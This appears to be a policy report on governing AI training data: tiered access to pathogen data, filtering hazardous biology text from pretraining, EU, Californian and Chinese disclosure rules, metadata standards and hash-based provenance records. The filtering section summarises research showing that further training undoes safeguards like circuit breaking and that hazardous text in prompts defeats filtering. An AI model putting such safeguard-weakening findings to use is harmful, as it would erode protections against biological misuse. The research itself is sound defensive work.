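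| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main condition of access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below (the vast majority of biological data) | None |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs |
| 2 | How viruses that threaten animals behave | Verified identity |
| 3 | How viruses that threaten people behave | Approval of each use |
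| 4 | What makes some variants more dangerous than known natural ones | Screening in advance |

For the top two levels, the data would stay in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where scientists run their own programs. They could take out only results that a reviewer had checked, and could not export the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data. This would fix the main weakness of the NIH's system, which sends out copies of data and relies on recipients to report what happened to them. The operator of a research environment can log every training run. Health researchers in England and the United States already work this way, but not at the scale of large AI training runs, which would need expensive secure computing.

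Scientists complain that NIH committees can take months to reach decisions, which are hard to appeal, so Bloomfield and colleagues also want guaranteed deadlines and independent appeals. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants. The restrictions would lift for a pathogen causing a major outbreak, when rapid sharing saves lives.

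The tiers assume that a model needs a particular kind of data to gain the matching ability, and some evidence supports this. The developers of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left out certain viral data, and both models then did worse on tasks involving those viruses. When researchers later trained Evo 2 further on data of the excluded kind, it improved at such tasks. But Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models predict how well viruses will do from genetic sequences alone, without the laboratory measurements that the upper tiers protect. If models can generalise that well, the tiers would need revision. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, also reports contrary evidence for ESM3, which testers often got to reconstruct hazardous proteins despite the removal of related sequences from its training data.

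*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a January 2026 proposal by the non-profit NTI for tiered access to biological AI tools themselves. *BioTIER* (2026) sorts the biological knowledge in language models into three sets. Developers would exclude the narrowest and most dangerous set from training data, offer the second through models restricted to verified scientists, and let models answer questions about the third freely. In *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, Judd (2026) argues for managed access partly on economic grounds, because American biological data is currently scattered across incompatible systems.

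### Training a model without hazardous text

Most of the text a language model learns from is already public, so it is too late to restrict access to it. The developer can still leave the hazardous part out of training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested how well this works by training several language models from scratch that differed only in their data. Each had 6.9 billion weights and learned from 550 billion tokens.

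The filter had two stages. First, software searched every document for technical terms drawn from about 15,000 papers on sensitive biology. About 8 per cent of the documents in the main training set contained at least two of the terms. In the second stage, a small language model classified the flagged documents as ones to keep or remove. The "strong" version of the filter skipped this stage and removed everything flagged. The "weak" version used the second stage only for the last 50 billion tokens, where it reduced the share of documents removed from about 9 per cent to 5 per cent. Even when the team ran both stages on all the data, filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training.

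The researchers measured the result with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the original set, so they dropped the questions that models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version, the model rated each answer separately, so it could not compare the options. Guessing would score about 25 per cent on either test.

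| Model | Sensitive biology, multiple choice | Sensitive biology, harder version | General ability (average of four tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing on the harder version. They still beat chance by about ten points on the ordinary multiple-choice questions, perhaps because they had learned tricks for such tests. Filtering took away little or none of their general ability.

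Filtering showed a larger advantage when the researchers tried to teach the models the missing knowledge. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, and a few hundred steps of this usually defeat earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of sensitive biology text. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text also didn't give them the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a leading method that scrambles a finished model's processing of hazardous text.

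An attacker could run more than 10,000 steps at little extra cost. The team's own attack took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be harder to get, since the collection they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make. Filtering and access controls support each other because a filtered model is safer to publish if the missing data is hard to obtain. Bloomfield and colleagues make the same argument for their tiers.

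### Where filtering stops helping

Filtering did not prevent a model from using hazardous information in its prompt. The researchers had Claude write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and text supplied in the prompt. This is a serious limitation now that many models can search the web, although a person could find the same pages with the same search engine.

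Filtering seems to keep models from learning hazardous knowledge, but not from behaving badly. Lee and colleagues (2025) found similar benefits in smaller models, but two other teams that filtered out toxic and harmful text found that their models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest an explanation. A precise scientific fact appears in few documents, so removing those documents removes the fact. But a model can be rude or obey a harmful request without any special knowledge, and it may need examples of such behaviour in its training data to recognise and refuse it.

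The models were also small and weak by current standards. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the ordinary science the filter leaves in, and the experiment cannot show how often that would happen.

Several leading developers said publicly in 2025 that they filter hazardous material from their training data, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they tested the result. An auditor checking such a claim would want to see the rejected documents. But a collection of all the material a filter removed as hazardous would be dangerous to release, and O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but withheld the text they had filtered out. An auditor would probably have to examine such text under the same kind of controlled access that protects genomic data.

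## Disclosure laws and what developers have published

Developers make voluntary statements about their training data, such as claims to filter out hazardous text. Disclosure laws replace some of these with compulsory statements. The EU and California require developers to publish a summary of their training data, and a Chinese national standard lists the records that a company should keep for each source. Disclosure laws are meant to give authors, regulators and researchers enough information to apply the laws that decide whether a developer may copy a book or train on it. A disclosure law does not usually decide this itself.

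### What developers have to disclose

| Rule | Acquisition | Use | Who sees the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | Main public datasets, crawlers, largest crawled websites, types of private, user and synthetic data | Measures to respect opt-outs and remove illegal content | Everyone |
| EU technical documentation (Annex XI) | Type and provenance of data, and how the developer obtained and selected it | Filtering and other curation, checks for unsuitable sources and bias | Regulators, on request |
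| EU rules for high-risk systems (Article 10, postponed) | Origin of the data and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection | Labelling, cleaning, errors, gaps and bias | Mainly regulators |
| California's AB 2013 | Sources or owners, purchase or licence, collection dates, synthetic data | Cleaning, date of first use, how the data serves the system's purpose | Everyone |
| China's GB/T 45654-2025 | Licences, contracts, collection records and user authorisations | Filtering, and sampling of the corpus | The company's assessors and regulators |

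The EU's AI Act requires a public summary for every general-purpose model on the European market, including open-source ones. Developers have had to publish one with each new model since August 2025, and they have until August 2027 for older models. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form. How much a developer must write depends on how it acquired the data:

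- For public datasets, it must name and link to any that makes up more than 3 per cent of the public data of that kind, such as text or images.
- For pages it crawled, it must name its crawlers, give the collection period, and list the top 10 per cent of domains by amount of content. It must also describe how the crawlers behave, for example at paywalls.
- For data that it licensed from rights holders, it need only say that such data exists and whether it is text, images, audio or video.
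- For other private data, it must name the main datasets if they are publicly known, and otherwise describe them in general terms.

The template requires developers to disclose much less about how they use the data. They do not have to publish the mix of sources, and they can report the total amount of text by ticking one of three boxes. The middle box covers one billion to ten trillion tokens.

The developer of the invented million-document corpus would have to fill in this form. It would describe the 200,000 scanned books in a few words under "other sources". If it had downloaded the 150,000 shadow-library books as a ready-made collection, it would apparently have to name and link to the collection, because the template treats any free and readily downloadable collection as a public dataset. It could list the hospital's notes as "private medical text" without mentioning the hospital's research-only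 condition, because the form has no field for it. For the web pages, the developer would describe its measures for respecting opt-outs but would not have to count the pages where they failed. An honest summary would therefore reveal the pirated books and perhaps the bypassed paywall, but probably not the misuse of the clinical notes.

Small publishers may learn little from even a complete summary of training data. Advocate General Szpunar referred rights owners to the summary in Like Company v. Google, but a small news site may fall outside the top 10 per cent of domains that it must list. The Commission merely recommends that developers answer enquiries about the other domains. The mandatory fields also exclude pages that a chatbot fetches live, although live fetching was a central complaint of the Hungarian publisher in that case. The EU AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces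 these rules, will not check whether a particular work was in the training data.

Annex XI of the Act covers use in more detail. Developers must document how they filtered and curated their data, and give this documentation to the AI Office on request. Those who signed the Code of Practice have promised to keep it for ten years. Authors cannot read it. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk.

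Article 10 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. It mostly concerns the quality of the data, which must be sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. Developers must also consider the purpose for which any personal data was originally collected, and a regulator could use that information to enforce purpose limitation. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

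### China's source records and sampling tests

China's standard GB/T 45654-2025 took effect in November 2025 and builds on TC260-003, a 2024 technical document. The standard is formally only recommended, but companies generally have to register public chatbots with the authorities, who expect the kind of assessment the standard describes.

The Chinese rules require different evidence for each way of acquiring data. A company needs a licence for an open-source dataset, a contract for purchased data, an authorisation record for user data and a collection record for data it collected itself. It may not collect material whose owner has refused collection, for instance through robots.txt. If a seller cannot vouch for the source and quality of its data, the company should not use it. The EU's public summary does not require companies to hold a comparable document for each source.

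Under TC260-003, whose approach the newer standard continues, a company samples each source before collecting from it and rejects the source if more than 5 per cent of the sample is illegal or "unhealthy". It repeats the check after collection. Human reviewers then read at least 4,000 random items from the whole corpus, of which 96 per cent must be acceptable. Software also checks at least 10 per cent of the corpus, of which 98 per cent must be acceptable.

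The human test allows at most 160 unacceptable items in a sample of 4,000. If 5 per cent of a large corpus were unacceptable, a random sample would contain about 200 such items on average, and the corpus would pass well under 1 per cent of the time. The test is therefore a fairly good measure of how much content the reviewers recognise as unacceptable. That content includes political material that the Chinese government forbids, so the standard also serves censorship.

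Sampling is much less useful for checking acquisition. The reviewers' list of risks includes intellectual property infringement, but the text of a novel does not show how the company obtained it. Only the collection record or the contract could show that, and the public cannot normally see either.

### The first European summaries

For months after the EU's duty began, the largest developers published a paragraph or less about their training data. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) collected what OpenAI, Google and Mistral, all signatories of the Code of Practice, had written about their new models. OpenAI described the data for GPT-5 in a single sentence, which listed public information from the internet, information from partners, and information from users and human trainers.

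In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz looked for proper summaries and developed a way to grade them. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) breaks the template down into 242 measures, such as whether a developer gives its name and whether it names its crawlers. An evaluator marks each measure as sufficient (1), partly sufficient (0.5) or insufficient (0), and a second person checks the marks. The marks, weighted by each measure's importance, produce a transparency grade, which reflects how clear and complete the summary is, and a usefulness grade, which reflects whether people can find it and act on it.

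The search turned up four summaries and a similar document from Microsoft. None came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta or xAI. Apertus, an open model from a Swiss public initiative, scored highest, with 93 per cent for transparency and 97 per cent for usefulness. Microsoft's document for its Phi-4 model scored 33 and 25 per cent respectively. Where the template has a question about public training data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

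These scores measure how well a developer filled in the form, and the evaluators could not check the answers against the training data. The scores also depend on how a developer acquired its data. Bria, which makes image generators, scored well partly because it trains only on licensed material, about which the template requires little information. Still, small teams completed the form, so larger companies can hardly argue that they were unable to. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), by the same researchers, suggests that the large developers were taking advantage of a year in which the duty applied but the Commission could not yet enforce it.

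### After enforcement began

The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reported that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 summaries in early August. By the start of December, the lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that seemed to need one.

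The lab had graded 64 of the 80 by then. The median grade was C+ for transparency and C for usefulness. The table shows its results for several large developers.

| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness | Models apparently missing a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ | 6 |
| xAI | 2 | C to C+ | C | 0 |
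| Meta | 3 | C | D+ | 0 |
| Microsoft | 8 | D to C+ | F to C | 1 |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C | 2 |

The missing-model counts are preliminary. The Commission lets one summary cover several models if its contents would be the same for each, so some of these models may not need their own. Google used broad labels such as "Gemini Pro family", so it was hard to determine what data went into each model. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the lab could not tell whether the two models were similar enough to share a summary.

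In August, the lab found that no developer had listed the websites it crawled, although the template explicitly requires this. Most said they had used Common Crawl but not which of its dated versions. A publisher that knew the version could search that crawl for its own pages. Mistral did not name its crawlers, so site owners could not tell from the summary which ones to block. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to remove illegal content, which does not show whether it used them on that model.

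The summaries were also hard to find. The lab found several only by accident, and OpenAI had put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act instead of with its model documentation. Chinese developers have begun to publish summaries. In August the lab found only one from a Chinese company, MiniMax, but by December it had also graded summaries from Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. More than thirty developers received requests, and one set of questions concerned copyright and transparency. The Office aimed these questions especially at companies that had not published summaries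 or joined its earlier voluntary talks, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web. Companies can also be fined for giving misleading answers. The requests may eventually show whether the Office treats a vague summary as a breach or is satisfied once a company has published something.

Voluntary disclosure has not filled the gap. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Its data indicators cover acquisition, including crawling, licensed sources and the use of customers' data, and later steps such as processing. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. IBM scored 95, partly because it gave outsiders enough detail to reproduce its training data. Yet the Dublin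 lab lists four IBM models without the summary that EU law requires.

### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to generative AI systems released to Californians since 2022. Developers must post a summary of their training data. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the twelve topics it must cover. The law addresses copyright more directly than the EU's template, because developers must state whether their datasets include protected material and whether they bought or licensed the datasets. But it has no standard form, and a developer could describe both a government website and a shadow library as "publicly available data".

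Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that industry groups objected that the bill was vague and threatened trade secrets. Legislators replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary", and let developers give the number of data points as a range.

OpenAI groups data from all its systems into a few broad sources, including public data, data from partners, users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It says it began collecting data around 2018. Google's brief statement covers products from advertising to YouTube to Gemini. Google acknowledges that the data may include copyrighted material and that some of it includes personal information. Anthropic published the most detailed disclosure of the three, describing in some detail how it acquired and processed data. But Shen and colleagues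 judged that none of these disclosures was specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or privacy.

xAI, the developer of Grok, also published a summary that names broad groups of data, but it had sued to block the law on 29 December 2025. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* gives the timetable. The company argued that California was taking its trade secrets without compensation, compelling it to speak, and enforcing a law too vague to follow. District Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026 to suspend the law during the lawsuit. He thought the disclosures were probably commercial speech, which US courts protect less strongly than political speech. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. But Bernal also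 saw a "distinct possibility" that the company would win in the end, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026).

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision ten days later. California argues that the summaries are factual product information that helps people compare systems. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief from a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supports the state. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, so it will not settle whether AB 2013 is constitutional. xAI still has to comply in the meantime.

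### Why the disclosures reveal so little

Shen and colleagues identify three gaps between what disclosure laws are meant to achieve and what they do achieve. One, the specification gap, is between a law's goal and the information it requires. Legislators hope that authors will be able to protect their rights, but an author first needs to know whether her book was in the corpus. She would need a way to search the corpus for it, and neither AB 2013 nor the EU's summary requires one. A statement that the data "includes copyrighted works" is true of almost any large corpus, so it doesn't help her find out whether hers was included.

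The enforcement gap concerns whether anyone checks what companies disclose. Advocates often compare data summaries to nutrition labels, but Shen and colleagues point out that the United States has enforced food labelling poorly. When regulators tested random samples in 1994, 48 per cent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The Food and Drug Administration nevertheless stopped random testing, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Data summaries are harder to check than food labels, because a laboratory can measure the vitamins in food, but a regulator with access only to a finished model cannot tell whether the developer bought its data or how many documents it used.

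AB 2013 does not assign enforcement to any agency or set its own penalties. California's attorney general will probably have to enforce it through the state's general unfair competition law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. An author could sue under the same law, but she would have to show that she lost money because the developer failed to make the required disclosures, which is much harder than showing that it copied her book.

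A developer that discloses fully may be worse off than one that discloses too little. If it names a shadow library in its summary, it gives authors evidence for a copyright suit. The penalty for an incomplete California summary is likely to be tiny compared with Anthropic's settlement over pirated books, even if a court counts many violations. Shen and colleagues conclude that a developer may rationally decide not to comply. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments, and Anthropic's EU summary does not list the domains it crawled. The omission does not prove that Anthropic was worried about lawsuits, since other developers left out the list too, but a company sued over scraping has an obvious reason to disclose little about it.

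This incentive particularly affects acquisition rules, because how a developer obtained its data is often the fact most likely to get it sued. The EU's fines could counter the incentive for large companies, for which 3 per cent of turnover is a substantial sum, but only if the AI Office penalises vague summaries as well as missing ones.

Even accurate summaries would have limited effect on how developers obtain data, because buyers who dislike one developer's methods can switch only if another developer behaved differently, and most large models are trained on much of the same web. Companies can also respond to a disclosure rule by over-reporting. After the United States required food labels to declare sesame, more products listed it, because companies face little risk from reporting an allergen too often. Google's statement that its data "may include" copyrighted material similarly protects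 the company against an accusation of concealment but does little to help an author. Shen and colleagues recommend designing disclosures for journalists, researchers and other specialists who can interpret them for the public, as the Dublin lab does with its grades.

### The trade-secret objection

Developers reply that a detailed summary would help their competitors. xAI says in its complaint that AB 2013 "hands competitors a roadmap" to its training methods. It later argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. California answers that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has identified no specific secret it would have to publish.

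Open Future argues that full summaries of training data would reveal nothing valuable, because every major developer trains on nearly all the public data it can reach. This argument is persuasive for most of a web crawl but less so for the rest of the corpus. Shen and colleagues note that outsiders know little about which data gave DeepSeek's R1 model its skill in mathematics and programming, even though anyone can download the model. That information would probably be valuable to a rival. Commissioned examples, exclusive licences and the exact mix of sources may also be real secrets.

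The Commission designed its template around the trade secrecy objection, so it requires the most detail about sources that rivals can also reach. The public therefore learns more about acquisition than about use, because developers most want to hide how they filter and mix data. Trade secrecy is a weak excuse for omitting the list of crawled domains, since site owners can often see a developer's crawler in their server logs, and the list does not reveal how the developer selected or weighted pages.

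## Records that make a rule checkable

A public summary is the developer's own account of its data. An outsider who wants to check it needs either more detailed records or the data itself. Shen and colleagues sort what a developer can disclose into five levels:

- dataset information (1a), such as the amount of data, the kinds of source and how the developer processed them
- supply chain information (1b), such as who collected the data, when, with whose consent and under which licence
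- membership access (2a), a yes-or-no answer on whether a given document is in the corpus
- subset access (2b), which lets someone see part of the data
- full access (2c)

Someone with full access can count the files, search for a document and draw samples, but may still lack the supply chain information. Suppose an inspector draws 100 documents at random from the invented corpus of a million. On average, the sample will contain 5 clinical notes, 20 scanned books and 15 books from the shadow library. The chance that it contains no clinical notes is only about 0.6 per cent (0.95 to the power of 100). Yet the inspector could not tell from the text that the hospital had supplied the notes for research only, or which books the developer had pirated.

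The table applies the levels to some common rules.

| Rule | Disclosure needed | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| No copying from shadow libraries | 1b | Someone who can see the download records |
| Training only on licensed works | 1b | Each licensor, for its own works |
| No training on pages with an opt-out | 1b for the signal on the day of copying, 2a for the page | The site owner, if the developer answers queries |
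| Research use only | 1b for the terms, 1a for what the developer did with the data | The supplier, if it can see both |
| Training data must be representative | 2b (a random sample) or 2c | A regulator or auditor |

Shen and colleagues doubt that a regulator could ever confirm that a developer had licensed all its training data, and they expect regulators to rely on complaints from owners. Access to check whether a particular work is in the training data would therefore help owners even under a rule about licences.

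Membership in a training dataset is hard to define. In Tremblay v. OpenAI, a US court let authors inspect the company's training data. An inspector who searches such data for a sentence from a novel will miss a paraphrase, a translation or a copy with typing errors. Under an exact-match test, a developer could therefore truthfully deny having a text while holding a nearly identical one. If the developer instead provides samples of its own choosing, outsiders can sometimes test whether a model trained on them, but they can hardly discover what the developer left out unless they already know what to look for.

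### What the standard formats record

Several groups have designed standard forms for dataset records. One of the best known, from *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018), is modelled on the sheets that accompany electronic components. Dataset creators answer questions about the dataset's motivation, composition, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance. The collection questions cover who gathered the data, how, over what period and with what consent. The answers are in prose because the form is partly meant to make creators reflect on their choices.

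Companies that buy a lot of data need records that software can read. *Data Provenance Standards* (2023), from a business consortium called the Data & Trust Alliance, proposed eight standards: source, legal rights, privacy and protection, generation date, data type, generation method, intended use and restrictions, and lineage. Each dataset would also carry a unique identifier for its record. In March 2025, the standards body OASIS (2025) announced a committee to turn these into a formal technical standard, with backing from companies including Cisco, IBM and Microsoft. OASIS published a draft in May 2026 and invited public comments until 12 June (*Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01*, 2026).

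Croissant, a format from the engineering consortium MLCommons, describes a dataset in a small file that training software can load. Version 1.1, described in MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026), can link a file to the data it came from, the activity that produced it and the person or program responsible. One example attributes a file to Common Crawl and gives the time the crawl ended. Creators can attach these details to a whole dataset, a file, a column or a single value. They can also attach conditions on use, including the consent codes that genomic repositories apply. MLCommons requires a licence and a creator for every dataset, but only recommends its method of recording provenance. An extension in MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024) adds fields for responsible AI, including how and when the data was collected and its recommended uses.

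SPDX and CycloneDX are formats from software security for a software bill of materials, a list of a program's components that lets a company quickly find out whether it runs a faulty one. Their maintainers have extended them to models and datasets. Because a bill of materials starts from the finished product, both formats can directly record which datasets a model was trained on.

| Format | Fields about acquisition | Fields about use | Link to a trained model |
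|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheets for Datasets | Who collected the data, how, when, with what consent | Past uses, suitable and unsuitable tasks | Only if the creator mentions one |
| Data & Trust Alliance standards | Source, legal rights, generation date and method | Intended use and restrictions | Identifier for the dataset's record |
| Croissant 1.1 | Parent data, activity, person or program responsible, licence | Permitted uses and conditions | Identifiers and file hashes that a training log could cite |
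| Croissant's responsible AI extension | Collection method, raw source, dates | Recommended uses, limitations | None of its own |
| SPDX 3.0 | Originator, download location, collection process | Intended use, preprocessing | A "trainedOn" relationship |
| CycloneDX (since 1.5) | Licences, the data's owners and custodians | The model's intended uses | List of datasets in the model's record |

Most of the fields about use describe what someone intended or permitted. An overseer can't enforce a "research only" rule with a field that just restates it. She also needs a record of the training run, to see what the developer did. The creator of a dataset cannot supply this record, because other people usually train on the dataset later, often without telling the creator.

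### Completed forms

MLCommons (2026) reports that 700,000 datasets now carry Croissant metadata and that Common Crawl has adopted version 1.1. The number measures how widely the format has spread, but it is weak evidence of what people have entered, since a repository can generate a Croissant file automatically from whatever description a dataset already has.

Dataset descriptions vary greatly in completeness. In a 2024 paper, Yang, Liang and Zou analysed 7,433 of them on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. All sections of the site's suggested template were complete in 86 per cent of descriptions for the 100 most downloaded datasets, but in only 7.9 per cent for datasets nobody had downloaded. The section on considerations for using the data had the least text. The low figure is less alarming because popular datasets matter most, but when a developer collects data privately,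 there are no downloaders to ask for better records.

Conferences can put some pressure on researchers to document their datasets. In 2026, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, began requiring responsible AI fields in the Croissant metadata files of datasets submitted to one of its tracks. According to *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026), reviewers will see a flag if the fields are missing, and authors can run a validator to check that the file is complete and correctly formatted.

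A validator cannot easily tell whether an entry is correct, or even whether it belongs in its field. The extension's specification has a field for the type of collection and recommends values such as "Surveys" and "Web Scraping", but in its own example, a set of satellite images of burn scars, the field contains "The dataset comprises 804 512x512 scenes". The main specification has a more consequential error. It describes one example policy as allowing research in general, but the example's code allows only health research. Software that followed the code would reject a historian whose research the description allows. Busy engineers will presumably make more such mistakes than the people who designed the format.

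### Why origin gets lost

For *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK whose companies use AI in their core business. Eleven described trouble keeping documentation up to date. Staff saw the updates as laborious admin work, and the records fell behind as the data and models changed. People then emailed or phoned colleagues to find out where data had come from, and occasionally tracked down whoever had collected it.

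Four of the 15 worried about data vendors that misrepresent consent. They said that vendors claim to be the original source of data they got from someone else, and that buyers cannot tell whether a seller has mixed data collected with and without consent. Even a buyer's careful records may therefore be inaccurate. McCormack and colleagues also cite research on companies that obscure the origin of personal data by turning it into synthetic data.

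*Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) identifies a further cause, based on interviews with 16 practitioners at nine organisations between April and June 2026. Different teams looked after the sources, the models and the checks, but nobody was responsible for the chain that connected them. A fault could pass through several stages that each looked correct. Companies also reused data for purposes its collectors had not foreseen, so the original record lacked information the new users needed. One participant worked on a language model whose developers accept only data with a permissive licence or an explicit contract, and spoke of "the impossibility of knowing what is legal data and what's illegal data".

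These are small samples. Nine of Gopinath and colleagues' participants worked on cars and other safety-critical systems, and McCormack and colleagues did not interview any machine learning engineers, so the interviews can't show how often the leading AI developers lose track of their sources. They do suggest that a better form would solve only part of the problem. A crawler can write its log automatically, and a training program can record which files it read. Such records are likely to last better than those that depend on someone finding time to write them, though someone still has to connect the crawler's log to the training program's record.

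### Two entries and one identifier

The invented corpus includes 20,000 web pages with a no-training signal, which the developer took from behind a paywall. If they all came from one newspaper, the developer's record of how it got them might look like this.

| Acquisition entry A-17 | |
|---|---|
| Source | The newspaper's website |
| Date | 3 March 2026 |
| Method | Crawler posing as a search engine's robot, which the paywall lets through |
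| Terms in force | Subscribers only; no-training signal on every page |
| Supporting record | Crawl log, with saved copies of robots.txt and the terms of service |
| File hash | SHA-256 hash of the archive of raw pages |

For a purchased book, the supporting record would be an invoice. When the developer trains on the pages, it makes another entry.

| Use entry U-52 | |
|---|---|
| Data used | A-17, and the identifier of every other batch |
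| Dataset version | Corpus 2.1, with the hash of its manifest |
| Filters | Removal of menus and duplicates; all 20,000 pages kept |
| Training run | Run 9, 1 to 24 June 2026 |
| Purpose | Commercial chatbot |
| Approver | Head of data |

The acquisition entry alone shows that the developer got around the paywall, but not that it breached the no-training signal, because the developer could hold the pages without training on them. The use entry alone looks harmless because it describes an approved run for an ordinary product. To find the breach, someone has to follow the identifier A-17 from the training run back to the terms.

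The same holds across the corpus. If the developer kept honest entries for every batch, an overseer could use the acquisition entries alone to find all 170,000 documents that breach an acquisition rule. Finding any of the 110,000 that breach a use rule would take more than the use entries, because the hospital's research-only condition and the no-training signals appear only in the acquisition entries. The identifiers would let the overseer find all 110,000. Without them, the developer could say that its filters had removed the clinical notes before training, and nobody could use the entries to contradict it.

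The hashes tie the entries to actual files. SHA-256 is a public procedure that turns any file into a string of 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that produce the same string. A manifest lists every file in a version of a dataset with its hash, and the manifest's own hash identifies that exact list.

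A version number is a less reliable way to identify the data used in training. MLCommons advises creators of continually growing datasets to keep the same version number when they only add newer data, and to omit hashes for files that are still changing. Two training runs could therefore use different pages under the same version number. To know which pages each run used, the developer would have to save a copy of the manifest when training began.

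Hashes also complicate the join, because removing the menus from a web page changes its hash. An inspector then can't match the cleaned page to the raw one by comparing hashes. The processing software has to keep A-17 attached to each page, or log the hashes before and after cleaning as a pair. When deduplication keeps one of several copies, that copy should carry the identifiers of all of them. A hash identifies only exact copies, so Shen and colleagues think hashing may suit timestamps and other records better than text that exists in many slightly different versions.

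### From assertion to evidence

The developer writes both entries itself, so an overseer needs a reason to believe them. One reason is that they were written at the time of the events they describe. US courts normally exclude written statements by people who do not testify, but they make an exception for business records. The record must come from someone with knowledge, at or near the time of the event, as part of the company's regular practice, and the other side can still show that it is untrustworthy. An automatic crawl log meets these conditions much better than a spreadsheet commissioned by lawyers after a complaint. For the same reason, the command histories that Meta has to hand over in Kadrey may be more revealing than a later explanation of its torrenting.

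People can reconstruct some records afterwards. In 2021, Bandy and Vincent wrote a datasheet for BookCorpus, a collection of self-published books that other researchers had gathered about six years earlier. They found thousands of duplicates and evidence that the collection broke the copyright restrictions on many of the books. But a reconstruction depends on what the files and old web pages still contain, so it can't recover an author's permission given in a private conversation or a signal that a site owner has since deleted.

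A record is also more credible if its author cannot change it without being noticed. A hash helps only if someone else has a copy, because a developer that alters a file can compute a new hash and replace the old one. The developer could deposit the hash with a regulator on the day it acquires the data, or publish a commitment, which is a fingerprint that fixes the contents of a dataset without revealing them. Neither step would show that the record was accurate in the first place. If an employee typed "purchased" next to a pirated book in March, the hash would prove only that the entry has not changed since March.

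To catch that lie, an overseer needs a matching record from someone with no reason to repeat it. The newspaper's server log would show that a visitor on 3 March identified itself as a search engine's robot but came from an address the search engine does not use. A bookseller would have its own copy of the invoice, and the hospital its own copy of the agreement. Because acquisition usually involves another party, an overseer can check most of the acquisition entry against records held outside the company. Training usually leaves no such outside record of the data used. Even if the developer rented its computers, the cloud provider's bill could confirm that a run took place in June and how long it lasted, but not which files it read.

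The outside record is sometimes missing or useless. The operators of a shadow library are unlikely to help a court. A vendor that lied about consent will produce paperwork that matches the buyer's, so the overseer has to check with the people who supposedly gave consent. If the developer took the newspaper's pages from Common Crawl, the outside record would be Common Crawl's download log, not the newspaper's log.

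### What the records cost

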